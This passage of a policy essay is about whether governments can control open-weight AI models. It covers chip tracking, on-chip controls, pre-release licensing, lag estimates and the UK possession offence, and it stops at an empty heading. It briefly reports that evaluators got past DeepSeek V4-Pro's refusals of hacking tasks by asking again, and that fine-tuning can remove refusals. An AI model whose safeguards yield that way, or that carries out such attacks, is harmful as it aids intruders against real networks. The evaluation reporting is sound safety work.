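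The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in private that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment on his account. On 30 November, the company weakened the industry's objection by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

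The bill may turn out weaker than its supporters hope, because it lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, and a department under pressure from industry might well choose the mildest. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement and includes "periodic" audits among the methods. Rehman sensibly objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

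None of this was law by 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They planned to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. The Senate's version of the defence bill had included the OVERWATCH Act since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, approved the package on 3 December.

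Location checks could make chip smuggling considerably harder. But they would show only where a chip is, not which model it is running.

### The hardware needed to run a finished model

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, or 1,560 gigabytes (GB). A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 15 GB.

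| Model | Weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 20 chips with 80 GB each, or 6 chips with 288 GB each |
| 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the B300 has 288 GB. A standard B300 server has eight chips, for a total of 2,304 GB, which would hold K3 with 744 GB to spare. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips is for serving many people at a good speed.

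One such server costs several hundred thousand dollars in the United States, too much for a hobbyist, but a medium-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. It draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as the four mining machines that Lee, a Chinese miner, could run in a rural house without standing out. Someone who can wait for answers may not need AI chips, because a server with two terabytes of ordinary memory can hold K3 and run it slowly.

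The disputed Qingyang deal shows how much more computing power it takes to train a large model than to run one. Its 32 servers, with eight chips each, would hold 256 chips. If a B300 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take all 256 chips 15 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. The same chips could run four K3 installations of the size that Moonshot recommends from the day they arrived.

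American policy reflects this difference, intentionally or not. The new rule on renting applies to a data centre only if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than a threshold equal to at least 570 H200-class chips. A large training cluster would exceed that threshold, but running K3 takes far less computing power. The export controls were never meant to restrict anyone inside the United States, where a company can legally buy a B300 server and run K3 on it.

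### How soon the same abilities fit on a home computer

K3 is about 50 times too large for the best consumer graphics cards, which have 32 GB of memory. These cards may eventually run models with similar abilities, because developers keep finding ways to get similar results from smaller models. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. On standard benchmarks, the small models matched what the best models had achieved six to twelve months earlier.

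If that lag still held, a model as good as K3 was in July 2026 would run on a gaming card some time between January and July 2027. This extrapolates from a measurement more than a year old, and the dates may well be too early. Small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, partly because developers tune them for the tests. They also store fewer facts, and long tasks such as searching a large program for security flaws need more working memory than a 32 GB card has. For the more demanding uses, the lag could plausibly be a year and a half or two years.

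The price of using a model has also been falling quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's finding that the cost of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware was getting only about 30 per cent cheaper each year, so most of the fall must have come from better and smaller models and from competition. Epoch AI's estimates of the decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A model that does the same work with fewer parameters is cheaper to run on a company's servers and easier to fit on a home computer, though server prices don't directly measure what a home computer can run.

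Developers themselves increasingly publish such models for home use. The Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with official instructions for running the smaller versions, and compressed copies for personal computers were also available. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio handle most of the setup. No export rule covers the graphics cards already in people's homes, and a government could hardly recall them.

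### Controls built into the chip

Some researchers want AI chips to enforce rules on their own use. In one proposal, FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip and a second processor that checks its work. The processor could prove that a training run had stayed below some limit without revealing anything else about it. Governments and chip owners could agree on the rules and update them later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests starting with three rules. Chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely, and report in periodically or lose some performance.

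Ansari examined 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each was to working. Cloud companies' billing records, for example, are already usable because they show who has rented how many chips and for how long. Counting a chip's operations in a way that its owner cannot falsify still needs research. One design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would have a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and would stop the chip when no authorised allowance is left. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, only half a per cent of the number on an H100, but they would be exposed to attackers. A single guarded processor is easier to protect, but the whole mechanism then depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers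 meant them for finding faults, and its owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software.

Enforcement is the least developed part. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary. It notes that most such mechanisms are still policy ideas that engineers could not yet build. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough by mid-2032 at the earliest and the end of 2034 at the latest.

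Chips sold before then would keep working without the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts this but argues that a rule can be useful without covering everything, and compares the controls to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a single old server is enough to run K3 for a criminal group, whereas each old car does limited harm and eventually wears out. The paper has a better answer for offline chips, which could check a licence locally and slow down when it expired.

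A country might also refuse to buy chips that foreigners can switch off. The more effective the American controls are, the more China gains from making its own chips, which will not contain American restrictions. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for much longer, and that developing the controls could take about as long as that concentration lasts.

Open weights also make the rule against unauthorised copies harder to enforce. A hosted model's owner can encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, but Moonshot has published K3 as ordinary files that any suitable computer can read. A chip would have to detect K3 from its calculations and block them, even after somebody had modified the model. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training among other computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying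 to fool them. Telling one language model from another is also much harder than telling AI training from weather forecasting.

### Which models hardware control reaches

Hardware controls are most likely to work on models that nobody has trained yet. Training a successor to K3 would require thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with excellent connections between them, and very few companies supply those chips. American controls have probably made training slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but they did not prevent K3, whether Moonshot trained it on smuggled, rented or legal chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that export controls "may buy time" but cannot decide which country leads in AI, and the record since 2022 fits that view. The delay will last only while Chinese chips remain clearly worse or scarcer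 than Nvidia's, which could be several more years.

Chip controls can limit how many people in China have fast access to a published model of K3's size. They do much less to limit how many organisations elsewhere can run it privately, because any of them can buy a server. A government could try to require a licence to own such a server in its own country, which might keep K3's abilities from most individuals for a year or two. Once a model of similar ability fits on a gaming card, licensing would restrict only the larger models released since then. Controls built into chips would arrive at least four years too late for K3, but they might still matter for the largest models of the 2030s.

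Hardware controls already cannot stop private users from running a model with 30 billion parameters, because millions of homes have graphics cards that can run it, mostly bought for gaming. A government that wants to keep such a model from the public has to intervene with the developer before the weights are released.

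## Control before release: licences and conditions on the developer

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can deal with one company instead of an unknown number of people with copies. Authorities have twice stopped large companies at the equivalent stage, before they could launch their cryptocurrencies. Facebook's Libra never launched, but the network Telegram designed eventually started without Telegram.

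### Libra and Telegram

Facebook announced Libra in June 2019. A Geneva-based association of companies would issue coins backed by bank deposits and government bonds, and Facebook's more than two billion users would be able to pay each other with them. Within weeks, leading Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Facebook to stop work on the project, and in September France's finance minister said he could not allow Libra to develop in Europe. In October two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they took part, regulators would scrutinise all their payment business more closely, and all three left the association within days.

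The association scaled down the plan, renamed it Diem and moved to the United States, but it never got regulators to agree to a launch. In January 2022 it sold its assets to a Californian bank for about $200 million. Libra needed licences, banks and payment companies, and pressure at those points was enough to stop it without a ban from any legislature or court. Former Facebook engineers later used the project's open-source code to build another blockchain, Aptos, but they did not have Facebook's users, the main reason regulators had worried.

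Publishing weights requires no bank or payment company, but Libra's failure shows that large companies may drop a project to protect the rest of their business. Similar pressure would probably work on Meta or Amazon. It would work less well on Moonshot, which has much less to lose in the United States.

Telegram, a messaging company, raised $1.7 billion in 2018 by promising investors a future coin called the Gram. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments in the United States, sued in October 2019, about three weeks before the launch deadline. In March 2020 a federal judge in New York barred Telegram from delivering Grams to anyone. He reasoned that the investors had bought Grams to resell them to the public, so the sale and the resales together were an unregistered offering of securities. He also refused Telegram's request to deliver Grams to foreign investors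 only. Telegram abandoned the project in May, then agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

But Telegram had already published the network's code. One group of outside developers launched a version in May 2020. Another kept Telegram's test network running and turned it into The Open Network, whose coins were worth around $20 billion at their peak in 2024. Telegram later adopted this network for payments in its app. The court stopped Telegram from issuing its own coins, but only delayed the technology by a year or two.

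An order to withhold weights could achieve more than the order against Telegram did. Outsiders needed only Telegram's code to start the network. Anyone with only a model's training code and the developer's papers still has to train the model, which takes close to $100 million worth of chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations. But the order works only if it comes before the files leave the company and the company prevents leaks. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers.

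The SEC could also rely on an existing law that required companies to register securities before selling them, but no general US law requires a developer to register a model or get permission before publishing its weights.

### American rules on publishing weights

The United States came closest to licensing weights in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule introduced an export classification called 4E091. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since people abroad could already download a more powerful model.

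Under the exemption, a company would have needed a licence to copy its weights to a data centre in many foreign countries, but not to publish them for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this inconsistency. The government never enforced 4E091. It dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and has since repealed most of it.

US export rules have long exempted most published information and software, meaning material that the public can get and pass on freely. An engineer may need a licence to email certain technical designs to a colleague in Beijing, but not if the designs are on a public website. If weights count as published software, publishing them ends the control. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis of US policy since 2018, cautions that the outcome depends on how officials classify the files and how the developer releases them. The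 Commerce Department could exclude weights from this exemption, as it once did with encryption software, and the courts would then have to decide whether requiring a licence to publish is constitutional.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an exception would be worth having. An article on software exports in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous, and recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to suit it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful about them, provided they are applied at the right chokepoints.

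Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order tells agencies to protect their own systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. Under the order, the National Security Agency also runs classified benchmarks of new models' hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the developer can still release it. The order rules out using these arrangements as a compulsory licence.

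*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up extensive administrative machinery. American developers also have reasons to cooperate. In June the government used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, and OpenAI restricted early access to GPT-5.6 for about 13 days at the government's request.

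The order is in force, but by August the White House framework for reviewing models did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is backwards, because developers cannot fix an open model after they release it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models in the review but rejects a ban.

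Congress may go further. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on a Reuters story). The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The three senators in charge, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have and had published no text by mid-September.

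The draft would apply to the most capable models, which Reuters said belonged to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three keep their best models closed, so the draft might not affect an open-weight developer for some time. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid companies to deploy very large models without first joining a federal testing programme. It has not become law either, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses.

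### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developer but does not require permission to publish weights. An open-source model is normally exempt from much of the Act's paperwork, unless it poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also decide that a smaller model poses it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

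These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though copies already downloaded would remain.

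The duty to reduce risks is hard to meet with open weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulating open models, points out that users can undo this by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on their own examples). Refusals can sometimes be overcome without fine-tuning. When testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked DeepSeek's V4-Pro to carry out hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, and they got past the refusals by asking again. A regulator would do better to require that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it refuses to use it.

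The Act covers foreign developers who make a model available in Europe. Meta or Amazon would find it hard to ignore the Commission, but a Chinese company with no European staff or property might risk ignoring it.

China has more direct power over the developers of the strongest open models. From June 2026, its officials held closed meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to advanced models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*.

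The draft that the commerce ministry published on 16 October was much milder towards open models. It would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a first release could still need a permit. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than three weeks after the draft.

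### How long a national restriction lasts

If one country stops a developer from publishing a model, the public goes without that model's abilities until somebody in another country publishes an equivalent. The time gained is therefore:

time gained = date of an equivalent open release elsewhere − date on which the blocked model would have come out

Blocking a model's release gains no time if an equivalent is already public. If the model is as good as the best closed ones, blocking it should gain about as much time as open models lag behind closed ones.

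Researchers measure this lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for releases since 2024, using an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

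The most thorough measurement for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it got about as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

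Several other groups have estimated how far open models trail the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two Chinese models (CAISI, 2026; Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). At Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) looked at general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) looked at hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

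| Source | Date in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | May | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General ability, best open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
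| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones, but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks therefore probably understate the lag. Estimates also depend on when the lag is measured, because it keeps growing until the next open release.

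A model's general score can overstate its hacking ability. By Raschka's measure, K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome. The best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41. The best estimate of the lag still seems to be four to seven months for hacking and two to six for general ability.

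These figures apply to frontier models, and American developers do not publish the weights of theirs. The best American open model in early December was Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's index, it was about as good as Claude Fable 5, released in June, and weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after K3.1 Pro became public. Blocking Ergo's release would have gained the US government no time, unless Ergo has a dangerous ability that K3.1 Pro lacks.

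China could have gained more time by keeping its developers' latest models in the country. The best open model on 3 December would then probably have been Ergo, and open models would have been about six months behind instead of three. An American restriction would gain the most time if it stopped Anthropic, Google or OpenAI from publishing their best weights, but none of them plans to do so.

In July the Washington Post reported that some people in the US government and the AI industry wanted a policy under which an American open model no more capable than the leading Chinese ones might get an easier review. The report had a single anonymous source, and no draft has appeared. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* rightly adds that a new model can increase the danger if it is more reliable or easier to use, even when an equally capable one is already available.

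### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download anything similar. The idea was tested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

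The nearest open equivalent was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. In Z.ai's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of finding known security flaws and came just behind them on one that requires exploiting flaws. Z.ai first offered the model only to chosen security partners. It delayed the public release for about two weeks of further checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. No American regulator had required this. Defenders had roughly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

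In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) found little sign of a disaster caused by GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. He concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", but became less confident after a wave of critical security flaws came to light in October. He still expected an expensive period of repairs, with attacks speeding up but no sudden collapse.

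The calm in September is only weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary, because defenders had spent the previous five months repairing software with Mythos and other closed models. A release in April would have given attackers the same abilities before most of that work was done. The calm also does not show that the delay prevented a disaster, because nobody knows how many of the repaired flaws would otherwise have led to attacks.

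A head start does not help with every kind of flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to identify flaws in the old version and built working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Every new fix creates another gap between publication and delivery, so finding old flaws early makes little difference. Mozilla could use the extra months to get updates to users faster, but the benefit would then come from the faster updates.

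A delay of a few months would help even less in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. A six-month restriction would delay that danger but would not allow enough time to develop and distribute the defence.

### Losing users to foreign models

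Opponents reply that restrictions mainly send users to foreign models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train a large model, and Just Security predicts that they would build on Chinese open models if American ones disappeared. Switching is easy and may save money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

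Lawfare gives an example from June 2026. The day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Z.ai must have finished the model before the order, and GLM-5.2 was months behind the models that Anthropic's customers had lost. Those customers had a substitute available, but the example gives little indication of how many switched to it.

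Both sides can be right, depending on which model the government restricts. Blocking a release that is ahead of every foreign open model would give defenders some time but inconvenience legitimate users. Blocking a model that is behind the Chinese ones, as Ergo was in December, would not hinder attackers and would only force the companies and universities that preferred an American product to change their plans. A general American restriction on open weights would at present mostly have this second effect.

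### Amodei and the open letter

The talk of a ban after Kimi K3 prompted two public statements within four days. One was an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 with 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also think open models make AI safer, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and outside researchers can examine the models for faults.

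The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website, that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. He asked for strict chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with much of the letter but did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

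Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free competitor of similar quality threatens that business. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI was warning officials about the risks of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed the letter by the following Monday.

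They disagree more about when the government should step in than about bans, and Amodei has the better argument about timing. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable with a hosted model, because the provider can still fix or withdraw it. With published weights, it is too late to do either by the time of the first incident, as the signatories' own admission about control implies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also supports tests that depend on a model's abilities, though it warns that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone and that keeping weights closed would only delay the problem.

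Testing before release is practical. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. The tests were preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run. But they still showed that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks.

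Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Whether K3 would have passed depends on where the government sets the pass mark. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 would have failed under a rule that no open model may complete such an attack, but passed under a rule against open models that match the best closed ones.

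Either rule would also have needed China's cooperation, since neither institute could order Moonshot to withhold the weights. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Without such an agreement, compulsory American tests would have covered Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since 4 November.

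## After release: copies and private possession

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government that wants to remove the model has to deal with everyone who downloaded it. Several developers have withdrawn models after release, but copies stayed online. The United Kingdom has passed a law against possessing one narrow type of model, but the law was not yet in force in late August 2026.

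### Why nobody can recall the files

A downloaded model is a complete working copy. It runs as well offline as on the developer's servers and never needs to contact the developer. Its owner can duplicate it, compress it, train it further or remove its safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights". A repository such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who already have the files can share them in other ways. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

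Bitcoin has no central server either, but a bitcoin is useful only while other people relay payments, miners add them to the ledger and sellers accept them. If a government drives away half the users, the rest will find their coins harder to spend. Weights are harder to suppress because a model works just as well after other people delete their copies. The last copy of K3 would write software as well as K3 does today.

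Bitcoin pays miners to keep its network running, but nobody pays people to store old models, so their weights can become unavailable. A BitTorrent download stops working once the computers sharing it no longer hold a complete copy between them, and interest in a model fades quickly once better ones are available. If the repositories dropped an outdated model, an ordinary person might struggle to find it a few years later. Anyone who had kept a copy could still use its original capabilities, though defences might have improved by then.

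### How much a large file slows copying

K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, or 1.56 × 10¹² bytes of eight bits each. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the download takes:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours

| Files | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
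| K3, heavily compressed | 540 GB | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout. Many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. At 20 megabits per second, one person would need a week to upload K3 to a friend, who could instead borrow a hard drive with the model on it. BitTorrent mostly gets around slow uploads, because 50 people uploading at that speed can together fill a gigabit connection.

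The size of the files probably deters people who are only curious. It hardly slows anyone who could run the full model, since a company that has spent several hundred thousand dollars on a server can wait an afternoon for a download. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Running K3 at home was much harder, and even Ollama, a program meant for home use, offered it only through the cloud, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

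On 29 July, two days after the release, an outside company called Unsloth published compressed versions of the files, as Faizee notes in *Kimi K3 GGUF*. Another developer compressed the model a little further and documented the work on Hugging Face under that title. Each of K3's main layers contains 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The developer cut most of the experts' weights to about 1.6 bits each and deleted the 64 experts in each layer that seemed to contribute least. The result takes up 540 GB, about a third of the original size.

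Compression makes the model clearly worse. On a sample of Wikipedia text, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next token, from 1.35 to 1.96. An attempt to get closer to one bit per weight produced an unusable model. The compressed files are also slow to run. On a server with eight H100 chips and two terabytes of ordinary memory, a slightly larger version processed its input at three tokens per second. At that speed, it would need almost an hour to process a 10,000-token program before starting to answer, which makes it of little use for searching large programs for security flaws.

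Compression has therefore made K3 easier to copy and store, but its full abilities are still not cheap to use. People can store and run a 30-billion-parameter model without sacrificing its abilities in this way.

### The LLaMA leak and later removals

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted its terms. A week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. The developer who compressed K3 used a version of llama.cpp.

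Meta responded with takedown notices under US copyright law, which protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes them when the copyright owner complains. GitHub took down a popular script for downloading LLaMA, but the script only fetched files stored elsewhere, and people could still get the weights through BitTorrent. GitHub had also removed the code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, after the US sanctioned the mixer in 2022.

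In July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download under a licence, so few people still needed the leaked files. Meta gave up its restrictive policy within five months, so nobody knows what years of legal pressure would have achieved.

Developers have since withdrawn models they had published deliberately. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 shortly after releasing it because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the code repository for VibeVoice, a model that can imitate a person's voice, after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. In both cases, users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online, which VibeVoice's licence allowed.

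Websites have had similar trouble. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban probably still reduced casual use, because most people would have looked for the models on Civitai first.

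Neither Microsoft nor Civitai pursued people who kept copies, so these cases are weak evidence of what a state could achieve by threatening such people with prison. They do suggest that a takedown has to reach every large host at about the same time. K3's licence lets people share the files, so a government that wanted K3 off the internet could not rely on copyright and would need a separate law.

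### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

The closest equivalent to a ban on possessing a model is a British offence aimed at child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" that somebody has made or adapted to create such images. The definition of a thing includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers weight files. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, and a director who consents to a company's offence is guilty too.

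According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an off-the-shelf image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The offence covers the adapted model but not the original, so the company that published the original has committed no crime, and neither has anyone who merely downloads it.

Someone who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does anyone who had no reason to suspect what the file was. A website is not liable for a generator that a user uploads if the site did not know about it and removes it promptly on finding out. Police and intelligence agencies have exemptions, and ministers can authorise AI developers and charities to test models, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI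 child abuse images at source*.

Parliament was more cautious about "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people. The same Act criminalises making, adapting and supplying them, but not possessing them.

The government announced the possession offence in February 2025, after a campaign by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. They brought a first group of provisions into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. In late August, eighteen months after the announcement, the official text of the Act still marked section 72, which contains the offence, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, so there were no prosecutions to learn from. A law that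 banned named models would be several model generations behind at that pace, but section 72 avoids this problem by defining a generator by its purpose.

### How police find offenders

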